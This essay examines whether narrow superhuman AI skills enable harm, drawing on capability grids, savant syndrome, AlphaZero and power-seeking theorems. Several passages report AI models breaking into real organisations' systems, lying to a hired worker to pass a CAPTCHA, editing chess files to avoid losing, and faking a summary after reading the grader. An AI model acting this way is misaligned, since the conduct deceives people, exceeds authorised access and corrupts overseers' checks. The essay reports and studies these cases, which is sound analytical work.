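# Whether narrow superhuman capabilities in AI systems enable harmful real-world action

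## What a narrow superhuman capability is

An AI system has a narrow superhuman capability when it performs one kind of task better than the best humans but has no such advantage at most others. Chess programs have had this kind of capability for decades. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, also has one.

The size of such an advantage is a poor guide to whether it can cause harm. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but poses no threat to anyone. By contrast, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of the company's Claude language models broke into the systems of three real organisations while working on security exercises with fictional targets. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, and they got in through weak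 passwords and similarly ordinary gaps that plenty of human hackers could have found.

The phrase "superhuman AI" obscures the difference between these cases because it groups together several properties that can vary separately: how skilled a system is, how broad that skill is, whether it acts in pursuit of goals (its agency), how aware it is of the wider world, and what it can access outside itself.

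### Level and breadth of skill

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance (depth) and generality (breadth). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks at which it reaches a chosen standard. Above the lowest levels, the comparison is with adults who already have the skill, so a program that writes English is compared with fluent, literate writers rather than with everyone alive.

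| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems (as of 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | calculator software, compilers | crowds of human workers, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
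| 4: exceptional (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | none |
| 5: superhuman (better than all humans) | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none; this cell would be "artificial superintelligence" |

The right-hand column is out of date. By June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* described current models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough. It did not count AlphaFold or AlphaGo as superintelligences, because each excels in a single domain. The grid's original placements were only approximate, because no standard set of tests existed to settle them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, found that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with people.

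A narrow system performs well only within a small range of tasks. Stockfish is a pure example because it can only take chess questions as input. Leading language models can attempt almost any task that fits into text or images, but their results are very uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the common word "jagged" for this. A jagged profile is the uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses of a system that can attempt many tasks. The grid allows for jagged profiles because a general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, and it may perform several levels higher on some of them.

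How jagged the best models still look depends partly on how they are scored. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. One question, for example, asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

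AI capabilities can also be uneven within a single field. Days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematician Timothy Gowers still doubted that language models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026). If they were, he argued, their speed would have led to many more results. That argument depends on the number of results so far, which can change within months, and Gowers expected his remarks to last mainly as a record of early August 2026.

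Whether a system is narrow or jagged matters more for harm than how good it is at its best skill. A jagged system is also ordinarily competent at many other things, and ordinary competence was enough for the Claude break-ins. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which a system acquires skills may affect safety, for example if it acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

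### From a trained program to an agent

AlphaGo and the Claude models are both neural networks, programs built from layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve the network's output. The two systems learned from different data.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. AlphaGo learned Go partly from professional games and partly by playing against itself, and its reward depended only on whether it won.

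Developers first train a language model to predict passages of human writing, using billions or trillions of examples, and the model learns a great deal about what the writing describes. Bengio and colleagues describe a second stage, post-training, in which developers make the model more useful by training it further on selected examples, rewarding answers that people prefer, and using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. On its own, the resulting model produces only text.

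A model can act through tools when developers wrap it in software called scaffolding, which treats certain pieces of the model's output as commands. If the model writes an instruction to open a web page or run a program, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes its next instruction, and the loop continues until the task ends or someone stops it. The resulting system is an agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the model, which generates outputs; the agent, which adds a way of selecting and executing actions; and the deployed service, which includes its permissions and the people responsible for it. An agent's memory and access cannot be inferred from the model alone.

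Agency comes in degrees too. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (power to change an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people), goal complexity and generality.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
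| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and the tool-using Claude receive the same score for autonomy, so AlphaGo's level of autonomy cannot be what makes it safe. The Waymo car does little besides drive, yet it has the highest efficacy score of the four systems because it moves a heavy vehicle among people and its mistakes cannot be undone. A narrow system can therefore still be used where its errors can kill people. The scores are rough. AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy because the rules of Go constrain it, whereas complete control of a simulated environment would earn a 3, but its effects are confined to the game under either score.

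### Strategic awareness

An agent can plan without modeling the wider world its plans affect. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts AlphaGo as a planner because it uses a model of its environment to choose actions that serve an objective. But AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, which requires a model of the world good enough to predict what gaining influence or resources would make possible. Carlsmith's rough test is whether a system's models would let it answer, about as well as humans can, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo's models cover only the Go board, so they cannot represent either question.

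Language models are trained on a great deal of text about power and computers, which makes them better candidates for meeting the definition, but knowledge alone is not enough. The system must also use that knowledge when it generates its plans. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify if it has no objective that the plan serves.

Strategic awareness matters because power helps with a wide range of objectives. If a capable planner can see this, it may have an incentive to acquire power and to resist people who would take it away. A planner that cannot represent power cannot reason this way, so it doesn't pose the same danger of resisting correction. It can still cause accidents. Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars have strategic awareness, for example, but they can still run someone over.

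Carlsmith also lists skills that would make such an incentive worth taking seriously. They include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy, all of which confer real power at an advanced level. The "Levels of AGI" grid ranks Stockfish and AlphaFold together at the top of the narrow column, but only AlphaFold's work falls under a skill on Carlsmith's list, scientific research, since the list does not include chess.

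### The intelligence and its outlets

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, emphasizes access to the means of acting on the world. He divides any actor into a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, and peripheral systems, or effectors, through which it alters the world. Effectors include network connections, laboratories, market orders and persuaded people. An intelligence without effectors, however clever or malevolent, "cannot affect human lives". Sotos compares it to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but unable to move or speak.

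Sotos notes that Stalin was not superintelligent but could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus. He could not have done so with the same brain in Switzerland. Sotos also points out that snakes bite five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them, so having a large brain offers people little protection. He concludes that people should worry first about the dangerous effectors that already exist and who controls them. Much of his concern is with savants, his term for systems that far exceed humans in only one or a few domains, including pocket calculators.

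The argument is hard to dispute in the extreme case, but it gives less reassurance than it seems to because Sotos rightly counts words as an effector. Any system therefore has an outlet if someone reads its output, which someone must do for the system to be useful. An outlet may also exist unintentionally, as the open connection in the Claude exercises did.

What an AI system can access also depends on its skills. Connecting Stockfish to the internet would change nothing, because it can only send chess moves. A model that writes code could reach millions of machines through the same connection. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a narrow capability can become consequential when it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision.

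### What a single skill adds to a chain of steps

Most serious harms need more than one thing to go right for whoever or whatever causes them. A serial chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed before an outcome occurs. If *p*₁ is the probability that the first step succeeds, *p*₂ the probability that the second does given that the first did, and so on, then the probability of the outcome is

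*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a chain has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole chain succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. A superhuman system that makes one step certain raises this only to about 39 per cent. If another step has a one per cent chance of success, the chain succeeds at most one per cent of the time, even if every other step is certain.

The gain is much larger when the superhuman step was previously the bottleneck. Raising one step's chance of success from one per cent to certainty multiplies the overall chance by a hundred. The effect of a narrow skill therefore depends on whether it improves the bottleneck, and on who or what can supply the remaining steps. The formula also describes only one attempt along one route, while real actors can retry a failed step or try another route. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against a universal product of capability,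 autonomy and access because the mechanisms differ and each step in a proposed pathway needs its own evidence.

### Three questions about any such system

Whether the system could do harm alone is a question about its abilities. The answer depends on its skills (including the mediocre ones), the actions its scaffolding permits, its effectors, and whether it can complete every step toward the harm without help.

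Whether a system would use a narrow superhuman capability to cause harm depends on its disposition, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it is able to do. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or users did not want. Carlsmith uses the term more narrowly, for unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. The Claude break-ins show why the definition should include means. In a fuller assessment in September 2026, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise but still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had pursued the exercise recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real.

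Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system as a tool, and it does not require the software to have agency or strategic awareness. The person supplies the goal, the general competence and the means of acting in the world. Sotos treats the person and the machine as one central system that is at least as able as a human in every domain and superhuman in the machine's speciality. Sotos considers this combined system a nearer danger than any superintelligence.

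Morris and colleagues likewise judged that the risks of narrow systems at every level, and of general systems below the expert level, probably stem more from human actions. They count accidental misuse as a human action, which would cover the configuration error behind the Claude break-ins but not the models' recklessness, which caused part of the damage.

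## Human savants and how far AI systems resemble them

Sotos borrows the word "savant" from medicine to describe machines. Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which someone with a developmental disability, brain injury or brain disease also has a skill far above the rest of their abilities. AI systems with one superhuman skill and many weaknesses look similar. Savants' skills, such as playing concertos or naming the weekdays of distant dates, don't cause disasters. The likeness therefore seems reassuring, but only to the extent that the reasons savants are harmless also apply to software.

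### Savant syndrome

The physician J. Langdon Down described savant syndrome in 1887. One of his ten cases was a boy who had memorised Edward Gibbon's history of the fall of the Roman Empire and could recite it forwards or backwards. Down called the condition "idiot savant"; "idiot" was then a medical term for severe intellectual disability. The American psychiatrist Darold Treffert proposed the present name in 1988.

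Savant skills vary widely in level. Treffert (2013), in *Savant Syndrome*, distinguishes three levels: splinter skills, such as memorising licence plates or bus timetables; talents that stand out even beside the abilities of people without disabilities; and prodigious skills, for which anyone would be called a genius. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* gives the example of the artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws minutely detailed cityscapes from memory. Only prodigious skills come close to being superhuman in the sense that Stockfish is, and as of 2009 fewer than a hundred living people were known to have them.

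How common savant skills are depends on how they are defined. The most quoted figure, one in ten autistic people, comes from a 1978 survey of parents. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) reported six in ten, partly because it included skills that people had once had and later lost.

| People surveyed | What counted as a savant skill | Share |
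|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 residents of US institutions for people with intellectual disabilities (1977) | the superintendent had identified the person as a savant | 0.06% |
| 31,300 people in Finnish care facilities (2000) | savant abilities, in a survey of the facilities | 0.14% |
| 5,400 autistic children (1978) | any "special ability" that parents reported | 9.8% |
| 254 autistic people (2004) | a current skill above both the person's general level and the level expected at their age | 13% |
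| 137 autistic people (2009) | an outstanding skill in the parents' report, or an exceptional score on part of an intelligence test | 28.5% |
| 254 autistic people (2014) | a skill above the person's general level and the level expected at their age, at any time of life | 62.6% |

Treffert and Rebedew (2015) compiled a registry of 319 people with savant syndrome from 33 countries. Ninety per cent showed their skill from birth or early childhood, and the others acquired it after an injury or illness. Among those born with the condition, the most common main skills were music (25 per cent), memory (20), art (19), mathematics (11) and visual-spatial or mechanical skill (8). Calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for any date) was the main skill of 5 per cent, and computing of 2 per cent. Extrasensory perception was listed as the main skill for 1 per cent. The registry is based on letters,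 emails and news stories that nobody formally corroborated, and it covers only savants who came to notice, who may not be typical.

Autism and savant syndrome overlap, but a person can have either without the other. Three quarters of the people in the registry who were born with savant syndrome were autistic, while Treffert had earlier estimated about half. Savant skills may also be less closely tied to disability than the definition implies. Treffert and Ries, in *The Sudden Savant*, describe 11 people whose skills appeared without any developmental disability or brain injury.

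### Kim Peek and Leslie Lemke

Kim Peek (1951–2009), of Utah, inspired the main character of the film *Rain Man*. *Inside the Mind of a Savant*, in Scientific American, reported that at 54 he had memorized 9,000 books and read a page in eight to ten seconds. He knew every US area code and postcode and could give driving directions within any major American city. He also had great difficulty with abstract thought. When his father asked him in a restaurant to lower his voice, he slid lower in his chair. He could not button his clothes and depended on his father for everyday tasks. His overall IQ score was 87, a little below average, but his scores on parts of the test ranged from superior to the level of intellectual disability. The psychological report concluded that the overall score was not a valid description of his ability.

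Leslie Lemke, a blind American pianist with an intellectual disability, played Tchaikovsky's First Piano Concerto flawlessly at 14 after hearing it once, as the theme of a television film. Treffert once thought that savants could copy but not create, and Lemke is his main example of why he changed his mind. At a concert in 1989, Lemke repeated a tune that a young girl had just played to him, then improvised on it for five minutes. He later composed his own pieces. Peek also went beyond memorising. He began learning the piano in 2002, and he could often tell from the style of a piece he had never heard who had written it.

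### Why many autistic people object to the label

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a large part of the autistic community considers the concept of a savant deeply problematic. People have often stereotyped autistic people as "idiot savants", although most autistic people have no savant skill under most of the definitions above. Even a highly gifted autistic person may not fit the label, because they may have no marked cognitive deficit.

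Straus (2014), in *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants*, argues that autism makes the special interest and the skill possible, and objects to the idea that the skill appears in spite of the person's condition. He prefers the phrase "autistic people who are good at things". Meilleur and colleagues use the terms "talents" and "strengths" because they find the assumptions behind the older terms discriminatory.

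Comparing savants with machines can make this worse by suggesting that a disabled person is a kind of device. Peek's friends called him "Kim-puter". In writing about AI, "savant" describes only uneven skills.

### Savant systems

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) uses "savant systems" for AI systems that combine abilities that are extreme by human standards with significant deficits. Sotos's use of "savant" covers pocket calculators, but Schneider, a philosopher, mainly means language models, which can connect information from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations. Her examples of their savant-like skills include writing a ten-page paper in seconds. The deficits she lists include invented facts, a tendency to agree with whatever the user already believes, and erratic behaviour. For instance, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a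 reporter's marriage.

Schneider uses the idea to argue that AI need not reach human-like general intelligence before becoming superintelligent, or better than people at everything. In the common picture of AI development, AI reaches the human-like stage first and then rapidly improves itself into superintelligence. But language models already far exceed people in some ways, so developers would have to weaken them to match a normal human, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that just to satisfy a definition. If developers repair the deficits and keep the strengths, a savant system could become superintelligent without ever resembling a person.

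The argument relies on a strict definition of AGI, which requires a system to be indistinguishable from a normal human in ordinary cognitive tasks. If AGI only means being at least as capable as a human at most tasks, every superintelligence is an AGI, and a system that improves step by step will probably reach AGI before it becomes superintelligent. But Schneider's practical warning applies under either definition. People who expect a human-like machine to appear before a dangerous one may overlook dangerous systems that are nothing like a human, including the networks of interacting systems that concern her more.

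### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on Schneider's work but reject an assumption that her supporters and opponents might share, that intelligence has a single scale with a human level somewhere on it. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. One set of weights may place a system above the average person, and another, equally reasonable set may place it below. A self-driving car cannot make a legal move when someone holds a chessboard up to its camera, the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and people cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

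They call minds that work like ours "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI has a different architecture and history. They therefore expect AI to mix superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one domain. They argue that neither brilliance nor a blunder at one task supports conclusions about a system's general abilities. A high IQ score may go along with wider abilities in people, but that is no reason to expect the same link in a machine.

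Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example of blunders comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture too slightly for people to notice and still make a classifier give it an absurd label. Critics took this as proof that the programs had not learned the concepts behind the labels. Experiments that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019 suggested instead that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people fall for optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

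When assessing what harm a system could do, mistaking a blunder for general weakness is the more dangerous error. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* reports that an earlier model in Anthropic's Fable series still could not count fingers. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, found that the first public Fable model would work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. Anyone who judged such a model by its failure to count fingers would have badly underestimated it.

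The conclusion is still a little too strong, because two abilities can be correlated without sharing a common scale, as height and weight are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses much information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. If a model's skills tend to improve together, excellence at one is some evidence about the others, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured.

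### The reassuring argument

Set out in steps, the reassurance that people draw from human savants looks like this:

1. People with savant syndrome have extraordinary skills in one or a few areas and serious limitations elsewhere.
2. They do not use those skills to cause harm on a large scale.
3. They do not because an isolated skill, however great, is not enough to cause such harm.
4. The skills of AI savant systems are isolated in the same way.
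5. AI savant systems will therefore not cause harm on a large scale either.

Savants plausibly do no large-scale harm, but their record is weak evidence about machines. Hardly anyone causes such harm, so a few hundred people would probably include no example whatever their skills were. Suppose someone checked all 319 people in Treffert and Rebedew's registry and found no case. If they were a random sample of savants, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of people) would exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one in a hundred. Savants' good record therefore cannot show that their particular mix of abilities makes them safe, though this is no reason to suspect them of anything.

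Savants also have human motives, which may affect whether their skills are used for harm. Peek was outgoing, and he and his father told their story to more than 2.6 million people on behalf of people with disabilities. Treffert gives families much of the credit for savant skills, because they discover the gift and encourage it with praise and love. Someone who wanted to use a savant's gift for a crime would have to deceive the savant or win them over.

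A program has no such attachments unless its developers build in a substitute. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, though this can fail. They cannot do the same with many narrow programs, because those programs have no information about what the user intends. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's structure whatever the protein is for.

Savants also have one body and a finite number of hours, which limited how much even a reader as fast as Peek could do. Developers can copy a trained model's weights exactly and run as many copies as they have computers for. Models can also divide up work. Toohey (2026) reports in *Working with Anthropic's new model feels like being a patron* that when Mollick asked a Fable model for a map of travel times, the model started cheaper models to gather data on 2,200 flights and on rail schedules.

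Copying an AI system adds no new kind of skill, but it allows many more attempts, which can greatly raise the chance of success. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a person with time for ten attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten thousand independent attempts make success almost certain. This helps mainly where a failed attempt uses few resources and does not prevent another, as when guessing passwords on a system that does not lock users out. It helps much less where each attempt needs a laboratory.

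### How the skills come about

Typical savant skills give little power over other people. About half the people in the registry who were born with the condition had music, art or calendar calculation as their main skill, and none of these is on Carlsmith's list of skills that confer real power. Computing could lead to hacking, which is on the list, but only 2 per cent had computing as their main skill.

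Savant skills arise from the way a brain develops, from injury and from strong personal interest, and no one selects them for their usefulness. Treffert mentions a nine-year-old who showed exceptional mechanical skill after a bullet wound to the left side of his brain.

AI developers mostly choose to develop skills that people will pay for. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that OpenAI even defines AGI by whether systems can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, names code and video as two areas where development has concentrated. Someone who understands code well enough to repair it can often see how to break it, so coding skill also interests criminals and armed forces. Morris and colleagues warn that an unexpected jump in the ability to find software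 flaws could endanger power grids or banks before defenders catch up.

The harmlessness of a savant skill such as calendar calculation is not evidence that an AI skill is harmless when developers chose it for its practical use. Not every skill developers work on is dangerous, however. They spent decades on chess, and a translation program may be valuable without being much use as a weapon.

### Islands of skill

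Even in people, savant skills are less separate from other abilities than Treffert's phrase "islands of genius" suggests. In the registry, 45 per cent of people born with the condition had more than one special skill, as did 71.7 per cent of the autistic people with a talent in Meilleur and colleagues' study. In Treffert's experience, training the special skill also tends to improve a savant's language, social and daily living skills.

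Single-purpose programs resemble human savants much more closely than language models do. Making Stockfish better at chess gives it no ability at anything else. A language model uses the same weights for all its tasks, so one round of training can improve many of them at once.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's profile is. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The result, *z*, tells how far the model is above or below the average person in units that are comparable across tasks. They cap it, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme skill cannot swamp the others. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the *z* values over all *N* tasks:

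*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

Here *z̄* is the average of the *z* values. A model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at every task has a *J* of zero. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two generations of Google's Gemini models and two tests, a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model | *z* for mathematics | *z* for visual puzzles | Average *z* | *J* |
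|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Both scores rose, and the weaker one rose more, which is the opposite of what one would expect from an isolated gift. Still, two tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, and Morris and colleagues chose these only to illustrate the method. The gap also narrowed partly because the contest's maximum score is 15 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already averaged 13.2, which left little room for improvement in mathematics. The human comparison groups differ too, since the people who take the contest are strong mathematics students.

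Properly testing whether skills rise together would require the scores of many models on many benchmarks. A high correlation could reflect a general ability behind all the scores, or it could arise because developers improve everything at once with more data and computing power. The distinction matters for theories of intelligence but does little to support the argument that AI systems' weaknesses will prevent harm. In either case, if each new model is better at nearly everything, a weakness that prevents harm today may be gone in the next release.

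### Where the gaps now lie

Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November 2026. He defined AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and said the model was "almost" there. He calls what it has reached "Jagged AGI". His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, which are much of what most jobs involve.

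The model did well at tasks that have little in common. Mollick gave it a small USB keyboard that he could find no public instructions for and asked for a game console. The model learned to operate the lights and the knob by studying the code of the keyboard's two companion apps, and it produced six playable games on the first attempt. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before bidding opened. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had produced it.

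Most of the faults were in taste and judgement. Mollick asked the model to turn a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something enjoyable. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game that involved ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He found no major factual errors in the result. He stopped the business experiment before launch, so it did not show whether the model could have kept the business running, and he doubted that it could do so alone.

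One user ran these trials and did not score them systematically. Downes (2026) found them convincing in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on Mollick's post, but could not afford to run the model long enough to check. The trials also provide little evidence about visual perception, which caused most of the errors in Kelly and colleagues' tests of easy questions.

If Mollick's description is right, these gaps are much easier to fill than Peek's were. Peek needed daily help with ordinary life, while Mollick thinks a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt at the business. A person with harmful aims could provide the same kind of supervision.

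### What survives of the comparison

The analogy is strongest when it comes to dependence on others. Peek could not have toured without his father, and a system that is superhuman at one step in a chain but useless at the rest cannot complete the chain alone. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a very jagged system may be less likely to escape human control than an evenly capable one, because it needs people to do the parts it can't in any plan that spans several domains. They say this still needs evidence.

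Whether an AI system's narrow abilities enable harm also depends on whether people or other systems make up for the abilities it lacks. People can do this deliberately, as when they use specialised scientific software, or without knowing what they are helping with. Schneider cites a case in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and told the person that it was visually impaired.

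A missing ability can also be dangerous in itself. Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend, for a system that has superhuman skill in a narrow domain but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system may pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences. Peek slid down in his chair because he took an instruction too literally. A program that made the same kind of mistake while controlling a company's servers could delete the company's records.

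## Game engines and pricing algorithms

Programs that play board games and programs that set prices can learn in much the same way, by trying actions and repeating those that score well. But a chess program moves a piece, while a pricing program can change what people pay for petrol. Both are narrow and neither has strategic awareness, so comparing them shows how much a system's effects depend on where its output goes.

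### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi starting with only the rules and no human games to study (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position as input. It outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win).

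Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations from the current position and builds a search tree whose branches are legal moves. At each point in the tree, it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable and that lead to positions with a high *v*. It then plays one of the moves that the search visited most.

During training, AlphaZero plays both sides. When a game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

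*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π*ₐ* log *pₐ* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the result badly. The second is large when the network's move probabilities *pₐ* differ from the search's probabilities π*ₐ*, so the network gradually learns to propose the moves the search favors without having to search. The last term keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better training examples.

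AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network focused the search on promising ones.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. That generality is in the training method, which Silver and colleagues used to train a separate network for each game. The chess network cannot take a Go board as input.

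Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero cannot plan for anything outside the board. Even if unplugging the opponent's computer would win the game, AlphaZero could not plan to do it, because its network has no input about the plug, its search tree has no branch for pulling it, and no training game rewarded doing so. Extra computers would also help AlphaZero win, because it plays better with more time to search, but it cannot plan to acquire them because it searches only legal chess moves.

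### The options an agent keeps open

AI safety researchers have long disputed whether capable agents tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made the idea precise enough to prove theorems about it. The paper models an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function *R* gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value *V\*ᴿ*(*s*, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state *s* can expect to collect.

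Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as its average optimal value over many reward functions, with two corrections:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V\*ᴿ*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

E is the average over the reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot influence. The factor in front converts the total over all future steps into an average per step.

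Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end collects *R*(*s*) at every step forever, for a total of *R*(*s*)/(1 − γ). Both corrections reduce this to *R*(*s*), which averages 1/2. In a second state, the agent can either stay forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It will choose the state with the higher reward, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the second state has more POWER. If the agent could choose among ten such states, its POWER would be 10/11.

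The main results do not depend on random rewards. Suppose the left path at a fork leads to state A and the right path leads to a choice between B and C. If one of the three states carries a reward of 1 and the others carry nothing, going right is best in two of the three arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if the right side contains a copy of everything on the left, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states favour going right as going left.

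"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives the example of Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. No other state can be reached from "game over", while a living player can still reach thousands, so most reward functions favour staying alive. A program trained only on the game may learn to avoid ghosts, but it will not learn to stop someone from switching off the console, because no state of the game represents this. Likewise, the only options AlphaZero can keep open are positions on the board.

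The theorems apply to agents that choose optimally in finite environments they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman programs rarely play optimally in complex environments, and that developers do not pick reward functions at random. They still expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases. Even if they do not, the definition implies that the same objective can create very different incentives in small and large environments.

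### Language models at the chessboard

A language-model agent playing chess can often act on much more than the board. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts a 2025 Palisade Research study in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, edited the game's files in a substantial fraction of trials rather than lose to Stockfish. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried such workarounds only after a hint that normal play would fail.

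Stockfish was by far the better chess player, but it could only answer with moves. The models could also change files, and the position of the pieces was stored as data on the computer. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the models' environment was the computer, and the chess game was a small part of it. The models had learned enough from training on text about software to recognise the other actions available. An engine could not gain the ability to change files by getting better at chess. This ability was more useful to the models because they were weak at chess and had little hope of winning on the board.

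The models had the knowledge and access to make the edits, but they also had to be inclined to make them. The study set up a conflict between winning and playing honestly, so it does not show how often models cheat when they could win honestly.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for the same tendency outside chess. Specification gaming means scoring well on a task by doing something that its developers or users did not intend. The researchers built eight settings that made this possible. In one, a model had to summarise a set of articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary. In another, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

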